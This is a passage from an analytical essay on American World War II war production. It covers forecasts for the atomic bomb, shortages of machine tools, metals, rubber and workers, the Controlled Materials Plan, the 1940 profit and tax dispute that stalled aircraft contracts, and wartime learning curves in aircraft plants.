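| December 1942 | Bush | Possibly the first half of 1945 |
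| August 1944 | Groves | Uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 |

The most pessimistic early forecast was the closest, although the committee made it before the project had much money or any real authority. Later forecasts mostly moved back towards it as engineers learned how hard the work was. But the committee was partly right by accident, because it had discussed a bomb only in terms of slow neutrons, which could not have produced a proper explosion.

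A single project can't show the shortest time a job could take, because a job that took 31 months might have been possible in less. Some of the Manhattan Project's delay was clearly avoidable. In the summer of 1942 Groves's predecessor put off buying the Oak Ridge site while he studied it further, and Groves obtained it within two days of taking over. The project could also have adopted thermal diffusion much earlier than 1944. Better choices might have saved several months, especially on the uranium bomb, which was held up only by a lack of material.

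The Soviet Union offers a rough second case. It tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima showed that such a weapon worked. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing nuclear information to the Soviets since 1942, including from inside Los Alamos. Even with this knowledge, they could not build the plants quickly. But the Soviet economy was poorer than the American one and badly damaged by the war, so a richer country with the same knowledge might have been faster.

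The view that the project could not have gone much faster is more convincing for the last part of the job. Nearly ten months passed between starting the first Hanford reactor and testing the bomb, even though the plants were largely built, the project was spending about $100 million a month and no other programme had higher priority. Some of that time went on the xenon problem, but most went on making plutonium, separating it and turning it into a weapon. A second set of plants would have produced more plutonium but would not have made the first batch available much earlier.

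## Which bottlenecks remained when money was no longer scarce?

In a memoir that Gropman quotes, Donald Nelson of the War Production Board later wrote that the hardest lesson of 1941 was that "a lot of money was not enough". Machine tools ran short first, then raw materials and then workers. Engineers also struggled throughout the war with incomplete drawings and changing designs. The Manhattan Project could use its AAA rating to get scarce goods first, but moving one order forward delays others. When every arms programme is urgent, a country has to produce more of whatever is short or order less.

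### Why doubling the budget doesn't halve the time

A *bottleneck* is the input or step that limits total output at a given moment. Suppose a country has enough machine tools to build 100 aircraft a month, enough aluminium for 120 and enough workers for 150. It can build 100. If it doubles its machine tools, output rises only to 120, because aluminium is now the limit. If it then doubles its aluminium, output rises to 150, and labour becomes the limit.

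A critical path limits how soon a single project can finish. Here is an invented aircraft plant, first with a normal budget and then with twice the money:

| Step | Has to wait for | Months | Months with double the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the parts | Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Put up the building | Nothing | 10 | 7 |
| Make the machine tools | Drawings | 12 | 12 |
| Install tools, train workers, fix faults | Building and tools | 4 | 4 |
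| Whole project | | 20 | 18 |

The extra money takes five months off the first two steps but only two off the project, because the toolmakers have a full order book and can't work any faster. The building is ready three months sooner and then stands empty for seven months instead of six.

If the toolmakers could deliver in 3 months instead of 12, the plant would be finished after 11 months. Saving nine months on the tools would save only seven on the plant, because the tools would then be ready before the building. Delivering them even faster would make no difference.

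American steelmakers ran into bottlenecks in September 1939, when orders poured in after war broke out in Europe. According to TIME's *Bottlenecks*, the rolling mills could roll steel faster than the working furnaces could make it, and those furnaces needed more iron than the working blast furnaces could supply. Companies brought old blast furnaces back into use. Furnaces need heat-resistant brick, so a Pittsburgh brickmaker had to more than double its output. The industry needed an estimated four months to raise its capacity to 85 per cent of the official figure, and a year to reach 100 per cent.

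*Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study for American emergency planners, concluded that shortages tend to "cascade" through the economy in this way unless someone resolves them quickly.

### Machine tools

Machine-tool makers were mostly small family firms with little capital to expand. Much of their work was close to craft work, and a specialized machine could take up to two years to build. Their customers' machines were old. Warner & Swasey, a toolmaker in Cleveland, surveyed 251 companies in 1939 and found that the companies had bought two-thirds of their machine tools before 1928.

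| Year | Machine tools, million dollars | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | 43,000 |
| 1940 | 450 | not given |
| 1941 | 775 or 840 | 110,000 |
| 1942 | 1,500 (forecast) | not given |

The 1939 figures, the higher figure for 1941 and the number of workers come from TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. The other figures are the trade association's, as reported in TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*. The two figures for 1941 may cover slightly different products.

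By Pearl Harbor the machine tool industry was delivering $100 million of tools a month. The War Production Board then asked for $166 million a month in 1942, or about $2 billion over the year. The trade association forecast a quarter less.

The industry's own figures suggest that yearly output of machine tools rose about seven and a half times between 1939 and 1942, and Gropman puts the rise at more than six times. Some accounts say output rose fifty-fold during the war, but fifty times the output of 1939 would be $10 billion a year, five times what the War Production Board asked for. Output peaked in 1942, according to American Machinist's *1940s*, so a later surge can't explain the difference. The fifty-fold figure could be right only if it started from a year with output of about $30 million, perhaps at the bottom of the Depression.

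A rise of seven and a half times in three years is still very fast, especially since toolmakers need machine tools to make machine tools. A toolmaker with 100 machines might use them to make ten new ones a month. If it sells all ten, it never grows. If it keeps half of its output, it grows by 5 per cent a month, and after a year it is making about 18 machines a month. But it is selling only nine of them, so its customers wait more than a year before they get as many machines a month as they did at the start.

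The real industry avoided the worst of this, since its deliveries roughly quadrupled in two years. This was probably partly because firms ran their existing machines for longer. Monarch, for example, switched to two shifts. Deliveries per worker rose by at least half between 1939 and 1941, which is consistent with longer hours, but higher prices and more subcontracting would have had the same effect.

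Officials were slow to see how much depended on these firms. Mason Britton, a former trade publisher who worked out the priorities for machine tools, found them convinced that the country needed new plants but generally unaware that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

The general shortage then ended quite quickly. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* dates the first surpluses of machine tools to 1942 and describes them as substantial by the middle of 1943. Yet Dodge's engine plant in Chicago was still missing a quarter of its machines late that year, probably because the surplus was mostly in ordinary machines, such as lathes, while engine plants were waiting for special ones, such as a machine to bore one particular cylinder.

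### Aluminium, copper and steel

In 1939 an official panel led by Edward Stettinius of United States Steel told Roosevelt that the country would not need to expand its steel or aluminium capacity to fight a war. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes the panel's report, which Roosevelt kept secret until after the war.

The panel was badly wrong about aluminium. In 1938 one company made all of the country's new aluminium and could produce 300 million pounds a year. By the end of the wartime expansion, the country could produce 2.3 billion pounds a year. Gropman puts actual output at 327 million pounds in 1939 and 1.8 billion in 1943.

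Copper production was harder to expand, partly because the mines lacked men. Shells, bullets and wire all needed copper, and by the beginning of 1942 the copper shortage was among the most critical. The government virtually stopped gold mining so that the miners would move to copper, and the Army released 2,800 copper miners from active duty. To save copper, manufacturers used aluminium in wiring and fuses, and the Mint used zinc in pennies.

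Steel output had risen 44 per cent by January 1943, but every large programme needed more steel. Merchant ships, warships and tanks used steel plate, and so did the new plants for aviation fuel and synthetic rubber. Nelson stopped production of more than 400 civilian goods that used iron and steel. Builders cut the metal in an average new home from 8,300 pounds to 3,200 by mid-1942.

In 1942 the War Production Board stopped work on all but the most urgent power stations, because it wanted the skilled builders for munitions plants. Private and public power companies linked their systems instead, so that whichever company was best placed could supply a given factory. Generating capacity rose by only 26 per cent between 1939 and 1944, but the board never had to cut anyone's power.

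Gropman gives electricity demand as 16.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 1939 and 279.5 billion in 1944. The first figure is almost certainly an error for about 163 billion, because 16.3 billion would mean that the country's power stations ran for the equivalent of two weeks a year at full output. On the corrected figure, the power companies supplied about 70 per cent more electricity with a quarter more capacity. They could do this because they had a lot of spare capacity, which the aluminium and rubber industries lacked.

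### Synthetic rubber

Japan's advance in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. The country had 540,000 tons in stock when it entered the war, and its civilian economy used about 500,000 tons a year. These are yearly totals of Gropman's quarterly figures, in thousands of long tons:

| Year | Natural rubber imports | Synthetic rubber output |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 949 | 8 |
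| 1942 | 283 | 22 |
| 1943 | 55 | 232 |
| 1944 | 108 | 763 |
| 1945 (partly estimated) | 134 | 945 |

(A note in Gropman dates the 8,000 tons to 1939, but the quarterly figures fit 1941 much better.)

Synthetic rubber had one of the highest priorities in the country, but output in 1942 was tiny. Output rose from 10,000 tons in the first quarter of 1943 to 122,000 tons in the last, two years after Pearl Harbor. That was roughly the pre-war rate of civilian use.

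The stockpile covered most of the gap. Together with imports and synthetic output, it gave the country about 1.13 million tons of rubber for 1942 and 1943. Civilians would normally have used a million tons in that time, leaving very little for the armed forces. The government therefore rationed tyres, rationed petrol mainly to save rubber, and had factories reclaim more old rubber. Without the stockpile, even unlimited spending on synthetic plants would have left the country desperately short for at least a year and a half.

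### Could the economy meet the goals?

By early 1942 some officials suspected that the arms programme as a whole was too large. The War Production Board had a small Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan, with research led by Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income. The committee compared the whole programme with the country's total income, materials and workers, instead of asking whether each weapon could be produced on its own.

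The committee discussed the results at its first meeting, on 20 February 1942, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946). It estimated that the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105 to $110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943. In December 1941, the schedule for 1942 had been $27 billion. Equipping an army of 3.6 million men would have raised it to $35 billion, which was still feasible. But the government had since enlarged its programmes for Lend-Lease, ships and new plants, bringing the total to $47 billion. Nelson decided to attempt this, although it was more than the committee thought feasible.

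Ordering more than a country has the materials to build can reduce output. If a country has steel for 100 tanks but orders 125 and divides the steel equally, it ends up with 125 tanks that are each four-fifths finished. Real factories did better than that, but some of the waste was serious. Gropman cites the historian Alan Milward, who wrote that the government helped to build whole factories that could never have obtained the raw materials they needed. Locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

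The committee also worried about whether weapons could get to the front. Tanks built for a huge army would be of little use without ships to carry them. In the First World War, each soldier sent abroad had needed 7.9 tons of cargo space for equipment and supplies. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's supply chief, assumed each would need at least 10 tons in this war.

The dispute over whether the economy could support a decisive invasion of Europe in 1943 peaked in the autumn of 1942. General Marshall, Somervell and Under Secretary Patterson strongly believed it could. Nelson and Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins leaned the same way at first but changed their minds, and Marshall reluctantly changed his too. This account is from the Hoover Institution's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of Jim Lacey's book on the economists. A key decision about the size of the armed forces followed,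 according to Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001).

The economists were probably right about 1942 and 1943. Aircraft makers missed Roosevelt's goals in both years. Munitions output was $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943, at constant prices. These figures exclude war construction, so they can't be compared exactly with the committee's estimates, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

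Nelson was too pessimistic about what the economy could eventually do. In 1942 he doubted that it could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, but it later supplied over a million more than that, and supplied them well. The military's goals may have been impossible mainly because of their deadlines. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of Nathan's committee, had stressed at the first meeting that goals should be rates of production and not just totals.

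### The Controlled Materials Plan

The government first tried to share out scarce materials with priority ratings. A factory had to fill orders rated A-1 before those rated A-2. But an official who gave a contract a low rating might take the blame if it was late, so officials tended to give everything an A-1. Contractors did the same with their suppliers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this "priorities inflation". The government split A-1 into ten grades in November 1941 and later added ratings above it, such as the AA-3 that the Manhattan Project received.

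A rating also gave a factory only a place in the queue, with no guarantee of enough steel when its turn came. Procurement agencies signed contracts for more goods than the available materials allowed, and manufacturers exaggerated their needs. HistoryNet quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson comparing the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone".

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Every quarter, agencies such as the Army told the board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The Army then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who kept what they needed and passed the rest on to their suppliers. Each share had a number, and a mill would accept an order that came with one.

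In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, about 27 per cent more than the board expected the mills to make. The board allotted 16.9 million, still 10 per cent more than it expected them to make. Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that the board may have allotted too much deliberately to keep pressure on the mills.

Many historians have credited the plan with the success of American war production. Eliot Janeway, the most influential of them, wrote that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He pointed out that munitions output nearly doubled from 1942 to 1943, the year the plan came into force.

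Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain this. It began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output was already at 86 per cent of its wartime peak. They also tested the monthly figures for changes in trend. Output of most kinds of munitions sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or in 1944. Only ammunition sped up again during 1943, and it did so in February, before the plan began. (The tests mostly measure how much output each month added, so they don't conflict with the fact that aircraft production grew fastest in percentage terms in 1941.)

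The shortages were also nearly over by the time the plan came in. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and output of each then fell because customers ordered less. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel allotments they had received, which suggests that steel was no longer desperately scarce.

The plan may still have helped. The agencies knew about it from November 1942, so they may have started cutting unrealistic programmes well before it took effect. If so, materials were plentiful in mid-1943 partly because of the plan. We also can't tell from monthly totals whether metal went to the right weapons, and Milward thought the plan had secured the steel for landing craft. But the economists' challenge to the goals in 1942 could have led to the same cuts.

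The plan probably improved the mix of weapons and prevented much confusion, but it can't have caused most of the growth in output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that munitions arrived late simply because factories take time to build. The lead times of aircraft plants support this explanation, since an average plant begun in early 1941 would have reached full operation in late 1943 with or without a better way of rationing steel.

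The plan also had a lead time of eight months between its announcement and the date it became compulsory. One reason may have been a shortage of staff. In the papers of Ferdinand Eberstadt, the banker who introduced the plan, the files on it are almost entirely about staffing, because it was very hard to find people who understood the control of materials and would move to Washington. Nelson fired Eberstadt in February 1943, before the plan had started.

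### Workers

Labour was not scarce at first, because unemployment was still high at the end of 1941. By 1944, labour was short almost everywhere. Factories and the armed forces needed many of the same men, and the draft kept taking workers employers had just trained. The War Production Board described its recruitment drive in late 1944 as "a race in a squirrel cage", with shortages in mines, foundries, textile mills and most aircraft plants. At the end of that year, James Byrnes ordered essential industries to make 30 per cent of their men eligible for the draft.

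Longer hours helped. The average working week rose from 37.7 hours in 1939 to 45.2 in 1944, which added as much working time as hiring one extra worker for every five already employed.

Women were the largest new source of workers. By 1943 they made up about a third of the workforce in aircraft production, or almost half a million people, and 38 per cent at Willow Run. Their share of the whole labour force rose from about 26 per cent before the war to 35 per cent at its peak.

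The country could have recruited many more women. About 60 per cent of American women aged 14 and over were still "at home", according to Gropman, compared with 30 per cent in Britain and the Soviet Union. The War Manpower Commission had no power to draft civilians into jobs or assign them to particular factories. The labour shortage was therefore partly a result of the government's unwillingness to make people take the jobs that needed filling.

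Recruits also needed training, and few of them had time for a full apprenticeship. The car companies had set up training programmes for war work by June 1942. Short courses could work because factories divided skilled jobs into small tasks that a beginner could learn one at a time. Planning the tasks, making the tooling and checking the results still took skill. At a Ford plant that made aircraft engines, about 3,000 of 15,500 workers were inspectors.

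### Drawings and design changes

A factory of beginners needs much better drawings than a workshop of craftsmen. Before the war, foremen kept much of the necessary information in their heads. They sometimes changed a part by altering a tool without correcting the drawing, and the drawings often left out how accurate a part had to be.

A working design was not always enough for a new factory to copy it. When Ford prepared to build the B-24, drawings existed for only about 80 per cent of the aircraft, and some contradicted each other. Ford's engineers redrew the whole bomber, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. American engine builders had faced the same problem with the Liberty ship's steam engine.

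Toolmakers can't design a die for a part until they have a reliable drawing of it, so a fault in the drawings can delay every later step. Money could pay for more draughtsmen, but only a few people understood the aircraft well enough to resolve contradictions in the drawings.

The designs also kept changing. Flight tests of the B-29 led to 900 changes before large-scale production began. Chrysler had to make more than 6,000 changes to the Wright engine it built during the war, which produced nearly 50,000 change orders. North American spent about two million engineering hours over five years redesigning the B-25.

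Manufacturers wanted the services to freeze designs, because each change could mean new tools and parts. Attempts to do so failed, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that aircraft and tactics developed too quickly for anyone to freeze a model for more than a very short time. Freezing a design would have given the Army more aircraft, but those aircraft would have been easier to shoot down.

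The compromise was the *modification centre*. A factory built aircraft to a fixed design, and crews then flew them to a separate site where workers added the latest changes. The Army Air Forces sponsored nineteen of these centres in late 1942 and 1943, at a cost of more than $75 million.

The work was very inefficient, because it is much harder to change a finished aircraft than one with its insides still exposed. In one case workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken only 9,000 to build. By some estimates, the centres used between a quarter and a half of all the labour that went into military aircraft. The upper end seems high, but even a quarter would be a very large amount of work.

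The centres may still have been worth the extra labour, because they saved time by letting the main assembly line keep moving while workers made the changes elsewhere. But the production figures slightly overstate the supply of combat-ready aircraft, because factories could deliver an aircraft, and the Army could count it, weeks before the centres had made it fit for combat.

### Idle plants in December 1942

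The four inland bomber plants were still running at a fifth of their capacity or less in December 1942. That was normal for plants of their age, but it meant they did not need more floor space.

The government had planned its buildings around the production methods of 1940 and 1941. As manufacturers improved their methods, they got much more out of each square foot than the planners had expected, so the country ended up with more factory space than it needed.

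The government authorized more than $600 million for aircraft facilities in 1943 and 1944, but a large part went on retooling existing plants for newer models. Retooling a single plant could cost more than $18 million.

By 1944 the main limit on munitions output was how much the services wanted. As they cut their aircraft programmes, the number of workers in plants under the Army Air Forces fell by more than 20 per cent, according to the official history.

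Some products were still in short supply. The Army Air Forces did not have enough Rolls-Royce Merlin engines in 1944, so it authorized a $40 million plant for them in Muskegon, Michigan, and a smaller one in Toledo. Neither could reach full production until sometime in 1945.

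## How much time was lost to hesitation, and how much was gained by early orders?

Aircraft procurement almost stopped in the summer of 1940 while Congress and the manufacturers argued about profits and taxes. This lasted nearly four months, but preparations continued, so it probably delayed aircraft by only one to three months. French and British orders, which began in 1938, probably gained at least as much time.

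The people involved could have shortened the stoppage by agreeing sooner, but no agreement could have removed the months toolmakers physically needed to build special machinery.

### The contracts nobody would sign

The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, as amended in 1939, limited profits on government aircraft contracts to 12 per cent of cost. On 28 June 1940, six weeks after Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, Congress cut the limit to 8 per cent. The manufacturers refused to sign contracts, arguing that wages and material prices were likely to rise and that they couldn't accurately estimate the cost of mass-producing new types.

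They also wanted to deduct the cost of new factories from taxable profits faster. They said the existing rules would make a company spread the deductions over 16 to 20 years, and they asked for five, or fewer if the emergency ended sooner. If a company built a $10 million plant and the orders stopped after five years, it would have deducted $2.5 million on a twenty-year schedule and the full $10 million on a five-year one. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, the faster schedule would save it $3 million in tax over those five years.

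A company that abandoned its plant could already deduct the remaining cost, but only in the year it abandoned the plant, when it might have little taxable profit. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen 1944), a War Production Board study, describes this and other partial remedies. For example, the Treasury offered to agree in advance how much of a plant's cost a company could charge to a contract. But the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy first had to certify that the plant would be wholly or partly useless afterwards, and they refused because they couldn't know that.

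In August, seven weeks after Congress had provided $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had contracts for 33, although Air Corps officers had been ready to negotiate since 15 June. In the 100 days to 20 August, the department ordered only 343 combat aircraft. Britain had 8,275 aircraft on order in late July.

Many people saw this as a strike by the aircraft industry. The companies had an alternative to American contracts, since foreign governments had paid them much larger profits, according to TIME's *Pegged Profits*. But the Army, the Navy and the Advisory Commission largely sympathized with the companies. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought that a capitalist country preparing for war had to "let business make money out of the process".

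### Why the settlement took until October

| Date in 1940 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 July | Advisory Commission approves a four-year write-off in principle |
| 10 July | Roosevelt ties the write-off to a new tax on excess profits |
| 8 August | House subcommittee proposes both in one bill, with a five-year write-off |
| 5 September | Commission objects to conditions in the Senate's draft |
| 19 September | Senate passes the bill |
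| 8 October | Roosevelt signs it |

The Treasury accepted the write-off in principle within a week, so most of the delay came from combining it with the tax on profits in one bill. The Commission wanted a separate bill because that would be quicker. But leaders in Congress would not help the arms makers until they knew how the government would tax those companies' profits, and Roosevelt agreed with the leaders.

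Another dispute followed in September. Under the Senate's draft, a company that took the write-off could not alter its plant without permission from the Army or Navy. If they refused permission, they had to buy the plant, possibly for as little as a dollar. The Commission replied that hardly anyone would risk money on such terms, and the Senate committee dropped them on 9 September. (Gropman dates the committee's narrow vote for the write-off, 11 to 10, to July. It probably came later, because the committee didn't hold its hearings on the bill until September.)

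The final law suspended the profit limits and allowed the five-year write-off. The Commission had warned that companies would not invest substantial sums without faster write-offs, according to *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (House Ways and Means Committee and Senate Finance Committee, 1940). Even with the faster write-offs, many companies and banks still thought the risk too high. By February 1941, federal financing of new aircraft plants was almost ten times private investment.

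Much of the summer's argument was therefore about how to attract private investment, most of which never came. On 25 June Congress had authorized the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to finance arms plants, so the government could have started paying for more of them itself without waiting for the tax law. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted to go further. He wrote in his diary that if private citizens would not supply arms on reasonable terms, the government should build its own plants and conscript managers to run them (quoted in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal*, 2013). Public plants would still have left the 8 per cent profit limit on aircraft, but Congress could have dealt with that in a much simpler bill.

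While they waited, the major manufacturers agreed at the end of July to start expanding their factories. On 15 August the War Department authorized them to buy tooling, materials and other equipment before they had signed contracts. These items cost more than the new buildings, and tooling often held up production, so the companies could start some of the slowest work almost eight weeks before the law passed.

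### The French and British head start

In November 1938 Roosevelt proposed an Air Corps of 10,000 aircraft. His main aim seems to have been to build up an industry that could supply France and Britain, according to *The Definition of Policies*, a chapter of The Army Air Forces in World War II. The two countries had started ordering American aircraft that spring, and by September 1939 they had ordered more than 1,500, mostly trainers and ageing combat types.

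American law banned arms sales to countries at war, so the outbreak of war in Europe interrupted this trade. On 4 November 1939 Congress lifted the ban for buyers who paid cash and carried the goods in their own ships. In March 1940 Roosevelt agreed to release the latest aircraft models, although this would delay the Air Corps' deliveries. In April and May the allies ordered about 6,000 combat aircraft. Britain took over the French orders when France fell.

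By February 1941 the buyers had also committed $123 million to extending plants and speeding up production, more than half of it before July 1940. Their orders roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to build aircraft engines, mostly before the American programme began. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* judges that this expansion brought forward the peak of American aircraft production "by as much as a year".

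The history gives no calculation for this, but its floor-space figures allow a rough check. Foreign money added 6.3 million square feet at ten leading companies. Without it, the industry would have had about 19.2 million square feet in January 1941 instead of 25.5 million. If growth in 1940 was steady, the industry had reached 19.2 million around the middle of that year. So foreign orders had put it about six months ahead by January 1941.

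The lead of 6.3 million square feet of floor space soon amounted to less than two months' growth, because the industry added an average of 3.8 million square feet a month during 1941 and 1942. If the orders brought the peak of March 1944 forward by a year, they must have done so mainly through engine capacity, trained staff and working production lines, which mattered more than buildings but are hard to measure. A gain of a year seems plausible for output in 1941 but rather high for the peak.

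(Stimson went further in February 1941, when he said that without these orders the country would have had "only a small fraction" of its aircraft plants. Foreign money had paid for about a quarter of the floor space, though companies also built some of the rest in the hope of foreign sales. Congress was about to vote on Lend-Lease, so he had a reason to stress what British orders had done.)

### Trial orders that came too late

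An *educational order* was a contract for a small number of weapons. It taught a company how to make them and showed the War Department whether the company could. The official history calls such orders potentially the most fruitful idea of the years before the Munich crisis of 1938. The War Department had wanted them since 1927, but Congress did not authorize them until June 1938.

The Air Corps received no money for them before 1940. It eventually got $14.5 million, but $11 million of that came only in 1941, to prepare Ford, Chrysler and Hudson for work on heavy bombers. By then the government was already contracting for bomber plants.

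One reason was that War Department planners thought other branches, especially the Ordnance Department, needed the money more. They were probably right, because the Air Corps already worked closely with its manufacturers. The orders would have been most useful for bringing in companies from outside the industry, such as carmakers. Aircraft companies opposed this because they feared new competitors, and the War Department deferred to them until 1940.

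An early trial order might have spared Ford some of its trouble at Willow Run. Making even a few aircraft would have shown its engineers how incomplete aircraft drawings could be. But a 1938 order could not have been for the B-24, which the Air Corps did not yet have, so Ford would still have had to redraw that bomber and make the dies for it.

### Plans for a war that started differently

The United States mobilized its industry for almost nineteen months before it entered World War II. Army planners had thought it inconceivable that the country would mobilize before a declaration of war. Their industrial mobilization plans of 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939 all started from "M-Day", which they assumed would coincide with the declaration. The War Department had also drafted laws to go with the plans, including one that gave the President control over industry, prices and wages. Congress was to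 pass these laws immediately after a declaration of war, according to the Special Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry's *Report on War Department Bills* (1936).

The plans were also thin. The 1939 version had 18 pages, plus annexes, partly because Congress allowed only 93 General Staff officers in Washington. Gropman says the planners expected a war on one front and did not foresee that the United States would have to arm its allies. In 1936 the Army's supply staff reported that it could equip the troops mobilized in the first month, but not with aircraft, tanks, anti-aircraft guns, gas masks, radios and several other items.

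Army officers had surveyed some 20,000 factories and earmarked about half of them for particular weapons. But the law required competitive bidding, so the Air Corps could not give a contract directly to the company it had chosen. By the time Congress allowed negotiated contracts in July 1940, the aircraft programme had become far larger than the Army had planned for.

Gropman credits the surveys with some success because more than 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to companies that officers had surveyed. This is weak evidence, because he also writes that officers had surveyed 30,000 companies by 1940, so most capable manufacturers had probably been surveyed.

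Roosevelt had political reasons to reject the 1939 plan. The Stettinius panel endorsed most of it but had no members from labour or agriculture, and critics saw the plan as a scheme to take the country into war and put military officers in charge of the economy.

### Could better organization have saved time?

Gropman argues that the United States could have produced more munitions more quickly, and perhaps ended the war sooner, if it had mobilized more efficiently. He writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that peak output "could have been even higher". Roosevelt set up the first advisory board in August 1939 but did not have an agency with firm authority until May 1943. When he asked for 50,000 aircraft a year, nobody told the Advisory Commission which types to build.

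The historian Robert Cuff puts more weight on the limits Roosevelt faced. Unions, farm groups and many of his own supporters opposed the Army's plan, and he needed their votes in 1940. Industrialists disliked government control and could refuse to cooperate, so he had to bargain with them. Public consent was still fragile in August 1941, when a bill to extend the draft passed by a single vote.

The timing of production is another reason not to blame the agencies for too much of the delay. Munitions output was already near its peak by mid-1943, so most of the growth took place under the weaker agencies that Gropman criticizes. A stronger agency might still have sped up that growth, particularly in 1940 and 1941.

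Technical uncertainty is another defence of the hesitation. In September 1939 almost 700 of the Air Corps' 800 first-line combat aircraft belonged to three models, all of which were obsolete by the time the United States entered the war. A crash programme in 1939 might have produced thousands more of these models. Even in 1940, planners had to rely on "educated guesses" to divide the Army's 36,500 aircraft into types, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

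This is a good reason not to order thousands of one model, but it doesn't justify waiting to order machine tools, build engine plants or train workers. Most of the planes that France and Britain bought before September 1939 were trainers or ageing models, but those orders helped build an industry that later made much better aircraft.

### How many months were avoidable?

The dates allow a rough estimate.

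| Delay | Months it lasted | Months avoidable | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft contracts, 15 June to 8 October 1940 | 4 | 1 to 3 | Congress needed a month to agree terms |
| Inland bomber plants, early September 1940 to February or March 1941 | 6 | 2 to 4 | Planning and contracts needed two to four months |

The lower figure for the first delay runs to 15 August, when the companies could start buying tooling. The higher figure runs until the law passed, on the assumption that no useful work was possible before then.

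The second delay was between General Arnold's proposal for new bomber plants and the construction contracts. The Liberty ship programme took ten weeks from Roosevelt's announcement to its first contract. At that pace, the bomber contracts would have come in November, about three or four months earlier than they did. The lower figure allows for the extra planning the plants needed because they depended on parts from several car companies.

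These delays mostly affected different factories, so adding them together would be wrong. The first held up aircraft orders and extensions to existing plants, and the second held up new plants. Some of the time would have been lost anyway, because companies that ordered machine tools earlier would still have had to wait for them. Hesitation by the government and the aircraft makers after May 1940 therefore probably delayed a typical aircraft programme by one to four months. The carmakers' resistance to conversion may have delayed engines and parts by several more months.

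The country could have gained far more by starting earlier. After war broke out in Europe, Arnold recommended twenty government factories, each costing an estimated $7 million and able to build 1,200 aircraft a year. The government mostly ignored this recommendation. If builders had started in January 1940 and taken the average 31 months, the factories would have been in full operation in August 1942, more than a year before the inland bomber plants. But before the German attack on France, Arnold had little chance of getting the money. The factories would also have needed new tooling for later models, which could have taken up much of the time gained.

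### Was the speed after 1941 really due to 1940?

The official history credits much of the success of aircraft production to "bold prewar action" in 1940 and 1941. This is largely right for 1942, when older plants and their pre-war extensions accounted for most production. It is probably right for most of 1943 too, because expansions took an average of 21 months to meet their new schedules. An expansion that began just after Pearl Harbor would have met its schedule only around September 1943.

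The early start in 1940 explains only part of the later production, though. The government contracted for the four inland bomber plants in early 1941 and enlarged several projects later that year. Urgency after the attack on Pearl Harbor also helped companies finish and fill the plants they had already begun. The production totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

The claim is weaker for the peak in 1944. By the time of Pearl Harbor, the government had committed a little over $1 billion to aircraft plants, about 30 per cent of its eventual spending on them. It seems to have committed roughly half in 1942 and about 20 per cent after that. Without the 1942 money, the industry would probably have levelled off well below its actual peak. But much of that money did not result in aircraft until late 1943 or 1944, however urgently the government spent it.

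## Did wartime pressure make factories more productive?

New plants took years to build, but plants already running could raise output by using their workers and floor space better. Aircraft plants did this, and heavy orders seem to have been part of the reason. But manufacturing as a whole probably became less productive during the war, though some economists doubt this.

Productivity here means output per hour of work, or per unit of labour and capital combined. It affects how fast aircraft come off a line that is already running, which is different from how long a country waits for the first one. If two plants with workforces of the same size each deliver their first aircraft after 18 months, and one then makes 50 a month and the other 100, the second is twice as productive even though the wait was the same.

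### The learning curve

A *learning curve* describes how the labour needed for each unit falls as a factory's cumulative output grows. The usual formula is

$$L_n = L_1 \, n^{-b}$$

where *L*₁ is the labour that goes into the first unit, *L*ₙ is the labour that goes into the *n*th, and *b* sets how quickly labour falls. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts labour per unit by 20 per cent, then 2 to the power −*b* is 0.8, and *b* is about 0.32.

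Here is a bomber that takes 100,000 hours at first:

| Bomber number | Doublings | Hours of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 64,000 |
| 8 | 3 | 51,200 |
| 16 | 4 | 40,960 |
| 32 | 5 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10,737 |

After five doublings of total output, each bomber takes about a third of the labour the first one did. The factory reaches that point after only 31 more bombers, but it then needs another 992 to cut labour by two-thirds again. If it followed the logistic ramp-up worked out earlier, with a planned peak of 100 aircraft a month, it would finish the 32nd bomber in its fourth month of deliveries and the 1,024th in its nineteenth.

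The learning curve starts at the first unit, after the months spent putting up the building and waiting for machine tools. Even a very steep curve therefore can't make the first delivery earlier.

Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in 1936, and Searle reported it for wartime shipyards in 1945. According to Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, it later became one of the facts that inspired economists' theories of long-run growth. The wartime figures for airframes in *The Production Record* are certainly impressive:

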